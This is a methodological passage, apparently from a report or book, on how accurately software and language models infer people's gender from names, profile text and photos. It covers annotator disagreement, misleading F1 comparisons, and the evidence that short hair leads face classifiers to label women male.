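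Annotators can mislabel a user's gender even when the profile states the user's pronouns. In Fränti and colleagues' data, the students' labels matched declared pronouns for 96% of the users who declared them, though the students could see the profile text. That figure probably comes from fewer than 100 people, and some of the mismatches may involve non-binary users. The students would presumably have made more mistakes without the pronouns.

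Disagreement between annotators also limits what a test can show about accurate tools. Pipal and colleagues had a research assistant label political scientists from public sources such as university web pages, and a second person labelled 75 of the same people. The two agreed on gender for 97.1% of the people they could label. The five tools tested, three language models and two name lookups, all matched the first person's labels 97% to 98% of the time. Because the two people disagreed about 3% of the time, a one-point difference between tools means little.

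Annotators are less likely to share a tool's mistakes if they have evidence the tool lacks. For *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations*, researchers labelled users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from their profile photos, posts and pages on other sites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw only a name and sometimes a location. Its agreement with the researchers was "moderate" on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Part of the disagreement probably comes from users whom the researchers could identify from a photo but the model could only label "unknown". These cases lower the score, but they reflect a real limitation for anyone who plans to label users from names.

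### How leaving out hard cases raises the score

Yang and colleagues excluded users with inconsistent signs of gender from their test and replaced them with users whose profiles were clearer. Leslie Hart, whose name suggests a woman and whose bio suggests a man, might therefore have been left out. The researchers did this because they needed labels they could trust and had no way to ask the users. But most users whom annotators can't label are ones a program can't label either.

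The effect on accuracy depends on how many users have unclear profiles. Suppose a tool is right about 97% of users with clear profiles and 60% of the others. If 30% of all users have unclear profiles, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 86%. A test that replaces the unclear profiles with clear ones would give 97%. Yang and colleagues don't state how many profiles they replaced, so nobody can correct their results this way.

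Recruiting people before looking at their profiles, as in the survey behind the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, keeps profiles that are hard to classify in the sample. But this method introduces its own selection bias, because it reaches only people who take paid surveys and are willing to share their handles. More than a quarter of the accounts were also no longer available when the models were run.

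Some of the highest scores come from tests with almost no hard cases. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) asked four language models to classify names from a men's list and a women's list by gender. They got 98% to 100% right. The researchers had chosen the names for another experiment because they clearly signaled gender, so the test checked the lists as much as the models.

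Photo classifiers are also tested on images unlike many profile pictures. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained small gender classifiers on the numerical descriptions of faces produced by CLIP, LLaVA and other image models. Most of the models reached about 99.9% accuracy on AgeDB, a standard collection of face photos. No one appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifiers could not score well by remembering individuals. But every picture in such a collection shows a face, whereas Fränti and colleagues cite a study in which software found a face in only about 30% of profile pictures.

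*Inferring Gender from Author Names with Local LLMs* (Herrero Solana, González-Salmón and Robinson García, 2026) tested 25 openly available models on nearly 200,000 names from 195 countries. The best models had an F1 score above 0.93 for both men and women, and every model with more than about 7 billion parameters did acceptably well. The names came from Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers people others have written about, so many of them may have been in the models' training data. Gender is likely to be harder to infer from an unknown person's display name.

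That study also reports higher precision for men and higher recall for women in all the models. This pattern fits a tendency to label ambiguous names female, although the study concludes that the models tend to label them male. Labelling ambiguous names male would miss more women, which lowers recall for women, and would count those women as men, which lowers precision for men.

Pipal and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model did worse on Chinese names than on the names of mostly Western political scientists. The models were right for 97% to 98% of the political scientists they labelled. Of the 10,000 Chinese names that the researchers also ran through Genderize.io, the models left 72% to 92% unlabelled and matched the name's majority gender for 82% to 88% of the rest. Genderize.io matched 70%, but part of the models' lead came from skipping difficult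 names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4% of the time.

Newer models may do better on such names, but their accuracy is limited because even a program that always chose each name's majority gender would be right for only about 80% of the people with the names in this test.

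## Why can men score lower than women?

Karbasian and colleagues found that their classifier had a lower F1 for men and suggested that this was because men's photos and posts reflect gender less than women's do. That may be true, but F1 can't show it, because a group's F1 depends partly on how many people are in the group.

### The engineering campaign

In the summer of 2015, the company OneLogin put up billboards around the San Francisco Bay Area showing some of its employees. One of them, Isis Anchalee, started the #ILookLikeAnEngineer hashtag when people online doubted that she was an engineer. Karbasian and colleagues collected 19,492 tweets posted between August and October with this hashtag or a close variant. Of the 1,434 accounts they labelled by hand, 353 belonged to men, 451 to women and 630 to organisations.

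Because Twitter limited how much data they could request during a campaign, their program used only a user's profile and one tweet. These supplied four groups of features:

- The name. The lookup tool genderComputer returned female, male, unisex or nothing.
- The text. A word-counting program sorted the words of the tweet and the bio into 94 categories, such as family and occupation, and gave the share of words in each.
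- The photo. An image network called VGG-16 turned the picture into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that mostly show objects and animals.
- The account data. These were the numbers of followers, accounts followed and tweets, and whether Twitter had verified the account.

Karbasian and colleagues trained classifiers on each of four groups of features alone, then on all four together. They repeated the experiment on a second set of 10,186 profiles (3,698 men, 4,024 women and 2,464 organisations), which paid workers had labelled for the company CrowdFlower. The researchers had kept only profiles labelled with full confidence, so the hardest cases were probably missing.

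All the F1 scores below except the name list's come from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The name list is a plain lookup.

| Evidence | Campaign, men | Campaign, women | Second set, men | Second set, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name list alone | 73.2 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Tweet and bio | 34.1 | 61.8 | 51.7 | 64.5 |
| Photo | 44.5 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 64.8 |
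| Account data | 39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 |
| All four groups | 77.3 | 83.1 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Men scored clearly higher only with the name list. Karbasian and colleagues inferred that women's photos and tweets vary less than men's, and that this makes women easier to recognise. Names would be the exception because a man's name indicates his gender as reliably as a woman's indicates hers. Karbasian and colleagues left the question of why men are hard to classify from content to later research.

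### Each mistake lowers both scores

If a test includes only men and women and the program labels everybody, every mistake is a false negative for one group and a false positive for the other. For example, the short-haired women whom the image network labelled male lowered men's precision as well as women's recall.

False positives and false negatives therefore add up to the same number for both groups, namely the total number of mistakes, E. If W is the number of women with a correct label and M the number of men, then

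F1 for women = 2W / (2W + E)

F1 for men = 2M / (2M + E).

The two formulas differ only in W and M, so whichever group has fewer correct labels has the lower F1. It may have fewer correct labels only because it is smaller. For example, if a program correctly labels 90% of 900 men and 90% of 100 women, it makes 100 mistakes, 90 about men and ten about women. Men's F1 is then 1,620 / 1,720, or 94%, and women's is 180 / 280, or 64%, a gap of 30 points even though the program is equally accurate for both groups.

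F1 can even favour the group with the higher error rate. Kwiek (2026), in *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, a study of highly cited scientists, had a validator check labels from Genderize.io against institutional and professional websites. The validator didn't know what the tool had answered, and could settle the gender of 259 people:

| Validator's label | Genderize.io: female | Genderize.io: male | Recall | F1 |
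|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 102 | 3 | 97.1% | 0.868 |
| Man | 28 | 126 | 81.8% | 0.890 |

The tool mislabelled 18% of the men and 3% of the women in this sample, yet men have the higher F1. Each group's F1 counts all 31 mistakes, so the group with more correct labels scores higher. The tool labelled 126 men and 102 women correctly.

### How much of the gap comes from group size?

Karbasian and colleagues did not publish how many men and women their program mislabelled. Readers can reconstruct the counts for the photo classifier from its F1 scores if they leave out the organisations and treat the test set as 451 women and 353 men.

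Correct labels and mistakes must add up to everyone in the test, so W + M + E = 804. An F1 of 63.5% for women means that E is 1.148 times W, and an F1 of 44.5% for men means that E is 2.490 times M. Together the three equations give about 354 mistakes:

| Reconstructed counts | Labelled female | Labelled male | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 451 women | 308 | 143 | 68% |
| 353 men | 211 | 142 | 40% |

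If the same 354 mistakes were spread evenly, so that the program labeled 56% of each group correctly, women's F1 would be about 59 and men's about 53. Group size alone therefore explains about 6 of the 19 points between them, and the remaining 13 come from men's lower recall.

By the same calculation, group size accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points in the second set, where the groups are nearly equal in size. It accounts for about 4 of the 6 points, or most of the gap, in the best version of the program, the campaign classifier with all four groups of features.

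These counts are approximate because they leave out organisations, and the program must have mistaken some people for organisations and some organisations for people. The published scores are also averages over ten rounds of testing. But the photo classifier's overall accuracy, 72.2%, limits how much organisations could affect the comparison between men and women. In any full table of counts that fits all the published scores, men's recall is still lower, with the program correctly identifying at most about 45% of the men and at least about 54% of the women.

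A lean towards the label "female" is enough to produce everything that Karbasian and colleagues saw in the photo scores, so the lower score for men doesn't show that their photos are less revealing. In the reconstruction, the program labelled 519 of the 804 people female, or 65%. That included 68% of the women and 60% of the men, so the photo made very little difference to the label. A program that ignored the photos and labelled a random 65% of people female would correctly label 65% of the women and 35% of the men, and would score about 60 for women and 39 for men.

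This lean is expected because women outnumbered men in both sets, and the more common label is the safer guess when the evidence is weak. A different threshold would have raised recall for men and lowered it for women on the same photos. *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), shows how large this effect can be. With one fixed set of scores, five ways of choosing the threshold gave recalls for one class ranging from 78% to 95%.

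The results from account data support the same explanation. Karbasian and colleagues also used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between groups. On the second set, using only account data, it scored 56.5 for women and 34.4 for men. This 22-point gap is larger than any that photos produced, although the classifier had no information about how men look or write. Labelling every account in the set female would have produced a score of 56.6 for women. A default to the largest group explains this result much better than differences in self-presentation do.

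### Do men's profiles reveal less?

The best evidence on this question concerns posts, and it goes against Karbasian and colleagues. *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,607 Twitter users who had stated their gender on other public profiles. Each user's gender was guessed by nine paid workers, who were shown 20 tweets at a time. The majority guess was right for 88.3% of the women and 83.5% of the men, so people misread men more often.

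The researchers then trained two classifiers on those users' tweets. The only difference was the training labels, which were the workers' guesses for one classifier and the users' own statements for the other. They tested both against self-reported gender on more than 11,000 other users:

| Labels used in training | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' guesses | 79% | 87% |
| Users' own statements | 85% | 85% |

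With self-reported labels, men were no harder to identify than women. The gap appeared only when the classifier learned from onlookers' ideas of how men and women write. In Flekova and colleagues' data, for example, workers overestimated how much men post about sport and business, so men who wrote about other things were easy to mistake for women. The comparison with the campaign isn't perfect, because these classifiers had many tweets per user, while Karbasian and colleagues had one tweet and a bio. Perhaps men reveal less about their gender in a single tweet. But if men's posts generally carried less information about gender, adding more posts should not have closed the gap completely.

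People don't always misjudge men's gender more often than women's, either. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game in which thousands of players guessed the gender of 200 Dutch Twitter users from their tweets. The majority guess was wrong for 16 of the 98 men and 16 of the 102 women.

The evidence on photos is thinner and doesn't settle much. Karbasian and colleagues get some support from a set of labelled Twitter users that Liu and Ruths built from 50,000 randomly chosen accounts. Mueller and Stumme took the photo-labelled users in their test from this set. A user got a label only if all three paid workers agreed about the photo, and 65% of the 12,681 users labelled were women. Men's pictures may show a recognisable man less often, but nobody recorded the original users' gender, so it is also possible that more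 of them were women. *Women Favour Dyadic Relationships, but Men Prefer Clubs*, a study of Facebook profile pictures, found that pictures of one woman alone were only 6.4% more common than pictures of one man alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

Men scored higher than women on the name list, even though there were fewer of them. This could happen because the equal-mistakes rule doesn't apply to the list. The list can leave a person unlabelled, which adds a false negative for that person's sex without adding a false positive for the other, or it can assign a gender to an organisation, which adds only a false positive.

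The list must often have labelled organisations as male or female, and often left people unlabelled. The published F1 scores and accuracy imply that it assigned between 970 and 1,000 male or female labels in the campaign set, which contained only 804 people, so at least 170 or so of those labels must have gone to organisations. In the second set, it assigned about 6,000 labels, so at least 1,600 of the 7,722 people got none. The men's lead of less than two points could therefore depend on which gender the list assigned to company names. This lead is weak evidence that names identify men better than women, and even weaker evidence that the other features identify men worse.

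### When men are the majority

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, men score higher than women, and the gap is larger. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* also used genderComputer. To check the tool, the researchers took 440 user names, of which it had labelled 352 male, 44 female and 44 unknown, matching the proportions on the site. Five paid workers classified each name and rated their confidence, and the researchers gave more weight to confident answers. Measured against the workers' answers, the tool had an F1 of 92 for men and 68 for women.

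Only one set of counts fits all the figures that the study gives for this comparison:

| genderComputer's label | Workers: man | Workers: woman | Workers: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 316 | 4 | 32 |
| Female | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Unknown | 14 | 3 | 27 |

False positives and false negatives add up to 58 for men and 25 for women. Men still have the far better score because their errors are few relative to their 316 correct labels, whereas women have only 26 correct labels.

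Group size explains most of this gap. On the 354 names that both the tool and the workers called male or female, every mistake again counts against both groups. The tool made 12 mistakes on these names, which gives an F1 of 98 for men and 81 for women. If it had made those 12 mistakes at the same rate for each sex, the scores would have been 98 and 83. So about 15 of the 17 points would remain even if the tool recognised men and women equally well.

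The counts also show that the study's first set of results swaps precision and recall. It gives women's recall as 59%, but that is the precision, 26 of the 44 names that the tool labelled female. Recall is 26 of the 33 names that the workers judged to be women's, or 79%. After the researchers corrected nine of the workers' judgements, women's recall was 83%, so the true rise was about four points rather than the apparent 24. The swap doesn't affect the F1 scores, because F1 treats precision and recall alike.

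After the corrections, the tool still found a larger share of the men (94%) than of the women. But the women's figure is based on 42 names, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 92%, so the test can't show whether the tool is much worse at recognising women or only slightly worse.

### Which measure to report

People usually look at F1 scores to find out whether a program treats one sex worse. Recall for each group, reported with the counts behind it, shows this, and adding more men to the test doesn't change women's recall. If a single figure is necessary, the plain average of the two recalls has the same advantage. Researchers call this average balanced accuracy or macro recall, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds that it treats all classes equally in a strict sense. Balanced accuracy is 54% for the reconstructed photo classifier, compared with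 50% for tossing a coin, and about 80% with all four groups of features.

Averaging the two F1 scores, as M3's developers did, doesn't remove the problem, because each score still depends on how common its class is (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025). Balanced accuracy, which averages the percentages of men and women found, can hide a difference between them. A program that finds 95% of men and 65% of women gets the same 80% as one that finds 80% of each, so the average should not replace the separate figures.

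Recall also depends on how the researcher chose the test cases. Kwiek's sample contained about equal numbers of people whom Genderize.io had labelled female and male, although only 21% of all the scientists it had labelled were labelled female. That kind of sample gives a fair estimate of precision, but it exaggerates how often the tool mislabels men. At the confidence threshold in Kwiek's main analysis, precision was 82.7% for women and 98.1% for men. Applying these rates to the 71,992 scientists labelled female and the 275,201 labelled male gives a recall of about 92% for women and 96% for men, so men score higher than women here but lower in the sample. The estimate is rough, because the sample also had too many names from countries where the tool often gives no label, but it shows that a researcher needs to weight the cases before comparing recalls.

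Someone who plans to use the labels also needs precision, and precision has to come from the population in question. If r is women's recall, s is men's recall and p is the share of women, then

precision for women = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p)).

In the campaign, the classifier with all four groups of features had a reconstructed recall of about 85% for women and 75% for men. Women were 56% of the people in the test, which gives a precision of 81% for the female label. On a site where 10% of users are women, the same recalls would give a precision of 27%, so nearly three out of four people labelled female would be men. The campaign's precision and F1 would therefore be misleading if quoted for such a site.

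Finally, the table of results needs a column for people who got no label. Pipal and colleagues report coverage, accuracy among the labelled names, and the share of all names labelled correctly. On their Chinese names, precision alone would make Claude Haiku 4.5 look much better than Genderize.io at finding women, because 92% of the names Haiku labelled female belonged mostly to women, against 69% for Genderize.io. But Haiku labelled only 10% of the mostly female names female, while Genderize.io labelled 62%.

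## Why are short-haired women labelled male?

Karbasian and colleagues mention short hair in a single sentence, in their paper's list of limitations. Their image network had labelled women with short hair male, and it hadn't learned masculine features such as beards. Their published scores imply that the network labelled about 143 of the 451 women male, but nobody recorded how many of the 143 had short hair, or how many short-haired women it labelled correctly. The remark alone therefore can't show that short hair caused the mistakes.

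The network was also poorly suited to the task. Its 1,000 ImageNet categories include wigs and lipstick but no beards, so its output gives little direct information about facial hair. Tests of classifiers built for faces provide better evidence.

### How hair becomes a shortcut

During training, a classifier adjusts its weights to make fewer mistakes on labelled photos. Any feature that tends to accompany a label helps, even if the connection exists only in those photos. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) gives the example of a collection in which every man wears glasses. A model trained on it could treat glasses as a strong sign that someone is a man. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut.

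Hair length is an obvious possible cause, because it usually differs between men and women and hair takes up much of the picture. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) measured how much of each face image was hair. In one set of photos, the most common share was slightly above 20% for men and between 35% and 45% for women.

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 900 of the women and 50 of the men have long hair. A program that used only hair length would classify 1,850 people correctly, or 92.5%. A program that also used the face would do better, but giving hair a lot of weight would still help it, because men outnumber women by 950 to 100 among the short-haired people in this set.

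Now the program meets a short-haired woman whose face, apart from her hair, favours "female" by 4 to 1. If hair and face are independent evidence, the program multiplies the odds:

4 × (100 / 950) = 0.42.

Odds of 0.42 to 1 that she is a woman are a probability of about 30%, so the program labels her male. With long hair, the same face would have odds of 4 × (900 / 50) = 72 to 1, a probability of about 99%, and the program would label her female.

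For people like those in the training set, this is the best guess, just as "female" is for someone named Leslie. It becomes a worse guess when the program is used on people with different hair. If half the women on a site have short hair, the correct odds for this woman are 4 × (500 / 950), or about 2.1 to 1 in favour of "female". But the program still uses the ratio from its training photos, so it labels her male.

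Training on equal numbers of men and women doesn't prevent this, since the invented set already had equal numbers. Pew Research Center also trained its models on equal numbers, and six of the eight it compared were still more accurate for men. Pew did not trace these gaps to hair, but they show that equal numbers don't rule out other imbalances.

Researchers often can't check for the hair shortcut with the labels they have. Many train models on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos with labels for features such as hair colour and baldness. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) notes that CelebA has no label for hair length, so the method's developers had to judge by eye whether short hair went with certain hair colours. Testing how a gender classifier treats short-haired women in CelebA requires sorting the photos by hair length first.

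### The parliamentarians

The main evidence about hair grew out of a study of skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial gender classifiers on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They based the reference labels on names and titles such as "Ms" as well as appearance, which gave the annotators evidence that the classifiers lacked. These were the error rates in 2017:

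| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned women | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

*Gender Shades* defines these rates as one minus precision, but they are actually one minus recall, the share of each group that got the wrong label. In the Face++ results, if recall was 78.7% for women and 99.3% for men, precision for women must have been 98.9%, which the paper reports as the true positive rate, another name for recall.

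Poor photographs don't explain the higher error rate for dark-skinned women. The South African portraits were about as sharp as the European ones, yet Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the dark-skinned women in them and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru doubted that skin colour was the whole explanation. They suggested that skin colour might be correlated with facial shapes or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training photos. Hairstyle would be one such norm.

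In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM rebuilt the set of portraits as closely as they could, with 1,204 people, and ran the August 2018 version of IBM's Watson classifier on it. The classifier correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

Muthukumar and colleagues first digitally changed only the skin colour in the portraits. Lightening the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women corrected five labels with a simple change of brightness and nine with a more realistic method. They conclude that skin colour by itself has a minimal effect, and most of the scores barely changed. However, the nine women whose labels were corrected were about a quarter of those Watson had mislabelled.

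The researchers also noticed that most of the dark-skinned women whom Watson labelled male had short hair. They sorted all the women by eye into short-haired and long-haired:

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy with long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Short hair goes with more mistakes in both columns, and more of the dark-skinned women had it. The table allows a rough estimate of how much this difference in hair contributes to the gap. Weighting the accuracies by the share of women with each hair length gives

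0.72 × 75% + 0.28 × 92% = 79.8% for dark-skinned women, and

0.46 × 90% + 0.54 × 99.5% = 95.1% for light-skinned women.

Watson was about 15 percentage points less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women. If the dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, Watson's accuracy on them would be 0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84.2%, which would close about 4 of the 15 points. Giving the light-skinned women the dark-skinned women's mix would close only 2.5. Most of the gap remains because Watson did worse on dark-skinned women at either hair length, by 15 points with short hair and 7.5 with long.

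The paper's numbers are inconsistent, though. The accuracies by hair length imply that Watson mislabelled about 43 of the 212 dark-skinned women, but its overall accuracy for this group, 82.5%, implies 37, and the text gives 33. The gap is wider for the 296 light-skinned women, where the hair table implies about 14 mistakes and the overall accuracy only four or five. Even if all five of those women had short hair, Watson's accuracy for light-skinned women with short hair would be about 96%, rather than 90%. The drop in accuracy for short hair among light-skinned women may therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

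According to the text, 29 of the 33 mislabelled dark-skinned women had short hair. But 72% of all the dark-skinned women did, so about 24 of the 33 would have had short hair if hair made no difference. An excess this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence of a link, but not proof that hair explains nearly all the mistakes.

The estimate of hair's contribution is more reliable than the individual percentages. By the counts in the text, Watson correctly classified 81% of dark-skinned women with short hair and 93% of those with long hair. At these rates, equalising the mix of hair lengths closes about 3 points of a 14-point gap.

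### Faces with the hair cropped out

If hair were the main cause, cropping it out of the photos should have closed most of the gap. Muthukumar and colleagues tried this with two other programs, because they couldn't restrict Watson to part of an image. Each program used an existing network to turn the cropped face into a list of numbers, and a classifier trained on CelebA then chose the gender. They reported two settings for the second program:

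| Network | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson face features | 66.3% | 80.6% | 14.3 points |
| ResNet-50, first setting | 82.5% | 97.6% | 15.1 points |
| ResNet-50, second setting | 75.4% | 95.5% | 20.1 points |

The gap was about as large as the 16 points in Watson's results on whole portraits. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that hair length isn't the cause. The experiment shows that a large gap can exist without any hair in the picture, but Watson may still have used hair, because these were different classifiers and a program trained on cropped faces has to rely on whatever remains.

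They also did not break down the cropped results by hair length. That would have helped because women with short hair may also wear less make-up or differ in age from women with long hair. If the programs still did worse on short-haired women with the hair cropped out, at least part of the difference would have to come from something other than hair.

To find out which parts of a face a classifier uses, Muthukumar and colleagues trained a fourth program, a small neural network, on about 163,000 CelebA photos. For each portrait, they then searched for the smallest part of the image that still produced the same label. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The lips in these fragments looked pink or red. The researchers suggest that the network learned this from celebrities, who wear more make-up in photographs than most people do.

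Make-up can therefore act as a shortcut, like hair. It could also compensate for short hair, and the network did correctly label some dark-skinned women with short hair, probably because of their lips and cheeks. A woman with short hair and no make-up lacks both cues. But the network was trained on photos cropped around the face, so this experiment can't show whether lips matter more than hair when a program is given both.

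Pew Research Center's *How does a computer 'see' gender?* gives another reason not to attribute every mistake to hair. Pew's researchers covered parts of staff photos and recorded when a classifier changed its label. Sometimes the label changed when they covered the middle of the face, and sometimes covering an ear or part of the forehead was enough. The areas that affected the label often differed from person to person.

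Cropping profile photos to the face is therefore not a reliable fix. It removes one shortcut but leaves others, and it also removes some useful evidence. M3, the model for Twitter accounts, uses the whole photo, so it can learn from hair.

### Changing the length of the hair

Muthukumar and colleagues thought it too difficult to change a person's hairstyle in a photo without changing anything else. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, avoided this problem by using artificial faces made with StyleGAN2, an image generator that converts a list of numbers into a realistic face. They had annotators rate 5,000 of these faces for hair length, skin colour, perceived gender and other features, then worked out which changes to the numbers altered each feature.

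These directions overlap. When the researchers simply moved a face towards shorter hair, it also became more masculine, which would have ruined the experiment. They therefore removed the overlap. With only two features, if h is the direction for hair length and g the direction for gender, the corrected direction is

v = h − ((h · g) / (g · g)) g.

The dot product v · g is then zero, so moving along v changes the hair without changing the estimated gender. The researchers applied the same correction to several features at once.

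The researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight related faces, with each set covering every combination of two hair lengths, two skin colours and two genders. Because the corrections were imperfect, annotators rated all 8,000 images again, and the researchers used those ratings instead of the attributes they had requested. They removed children, teenagers, fake-looking images and faces with unclear features, which left 5,335 images. They tested two classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset meant to be more balanced by race, gender and age.

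The two classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. Skin colour had no consistent effect, although both had done worst on dark-skinned women when the researchers ran them on real parliamentarians. In a regression that predicted errors from all the rated features at once, hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

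This is the best evidence that short hair itself causes some of the mistakes, because the test compared versions of the same face. It may understate the problem, since the reference label was perceived gender and the test therefore missed cases in which short hair misled both the annotators and the classifier.

However, the faces were synthetic and the classifiers were research models, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a commercial product. The generator also made unintended changes. For example, it tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, and the annotators had not rated earrings. The earrings could make dark-skinned women easier to classify and hide part of any effect of skin colour.

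Balakrishnan and colleagues believe that hair explains why the earlier studies seemed to find a problem with skin colour. They write that almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% in their own version of the set. The portraits come from the same parliaments, so the two teams must have drawn the line between short and long hair in different places. With a stricter definition of short hair, the light- and dark-skinned women would differ more in hair length, and hair might account for more than the estimated 4 points of the 15-point gap. Recalculating the estimate would require Watson's accuracy for each hair length under the stricter definition, which neither paper gives.

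*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) cites both papers and names hairstyle as one of the main reasons gender classifiers do worse on women. The results from synthetic faces support this explanation better than those from cropped photos. Hair length probably causes errors, but it is still uncertain how much it contributes to the accuracy gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. The cropped photos suggest that facial features and make-up account for a good part of that gap.

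The two papers agree more about the remedy, as both call for more varied training photos. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas an engineer following *Gender Shades* might add only dark-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues want photos that vary by profession, culture and income as well as ethnicity, instead of relying on photos of celebrities, who tend to look like stereotypes of their gender.

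### Long-haired men

A classifier that treats long hair as a sign of a woman should also mislabel long-haired men. In the invented training set, a long-haired man whose face favours "male" by 4 to 1 would have odds of 18 / 4, or 4.5 to 1, in favour of "female". *Gender*, Amazon's documentation for its Rekognition service, warns that a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labelled "female".

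Neither of the main studies could test the idea properly. All the men in the portraits that Muthukumar and colleagues used had short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues created images of men with longer hair and found almost no effect on the error rate, but the image generator often added beards. A beard is such strong evidence for "male" that it could easily outweigh the hair. The result is therefore weak evidence about clean-shaven men with long hair.

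Amazon's documentation recommends using the labels for totals, such as the percentage of women on a social media platform. Mislabelled short-haired women and long-haired men cancel out in a total if there are equally many of each. But *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* found that women's hairstyles varied more than men's in the photos it studied. If more women have short hair than men have long hair, the program will probably undercount women.

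### Do newer models still make the mistake?

Some commercial classifiers improved quickly after *Gender Shades*. VentureBeat reported that in follow-up tests by MIT researchers during 2018, Microsoft's error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, while Amazon's Rekognition labelled 31% of them male. With an error rate of 1.5%, Microsoft's classifier can't have mislabelled many of these women because of short hair, at least on the photos in that test.

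The accuracy of about 99.9% in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* doesn't show how often newer models mislabel short-haired women, because the paper does not separate the results by hair length. If every error involved a short-haired woman, the error rate for this group would be about 2% if they made up 5% of the test photos, and about 20% if they made up 0.5%.

Newer models still associate hair and other details of appearance with gender. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the predictions of a gender classifier built on CLIP were clearly related to beards, blonde hair and glasses. Experiments that strengthened or weakened these concepts inside the model supported the link. Unlike the network used by Karbasian and colleagues, this one had learned about beards. Hair length was not among the six concepts tested.

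*SCALEX* (2025) compared an image generator's internal representations of haircut descriptions with those of prompts for a man and a woman. Buzz cuts and other short, simple haircuts were closer to "man", although the descriptions did not mention gender. Descriptions closer to "woman" also produced more images that CLIP labelled female. Part of that agreement could come from CLIP using hair to choose the label, so it is better evidence that the two models share an association between hair and gender than of what people would see in the pictures.

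Models may learn similar associations from text. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each of 316 phrases about appearance to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Participants associated 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. Sixteen language models partly reproduced these ratings, but matched them less well for associations with men. If a vision-language model describes a photo in words before choosing a gender, the wording could bias its choice even when the description is accurate.

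*StylisticBias* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of hair length in current models that take both images and text. It varied one feature of a person's appearance at a time and measured the change in a social bias score. A full beard or red lipstick shifted the score by about 0.06 to 0.10, while changes in hair length shifted it by at most about 0.02. This is some reason to think that beards and make-up now matter more than hair. But the score measures social judgements, and a model could rely on hair to choose a gender even if hair has little effect on those judgements.

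Some developers use hair as a cue on purpose. *When Gender is Hard to See* (2025) describes a system that uses hairstyle, clothing, footwear and accessories to recognise gender from a distance, where the face is too small to help much. Such a system can be accurate for most people and still make the mistake that Karbasian and colleagues noticed, because a woman with short hair and plain clothes provides few other cues.

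None of these recent papers reports how often a current model gives short-haired women the wrong gender label. The error is probably rarer in clear face photos than it was in 2017, but its frequency in ordinary profile pictures is unknown. A direct test is now much easier. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edited the hair in 160 real CelebA photos to see whether classifiers changed their predictions. To lengthen hair, the researchers painted rough strocks of the hair colour where it should grow, and to shorten it they painted over it in the background colour. An image model then turned the strokes into a realistic picture and left the rest of the photo unchanged. A researcher could use the same method to shorten women's hair in profile photos and count how many of their labels changed to "male".

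## What happens when the name or the photo says little?

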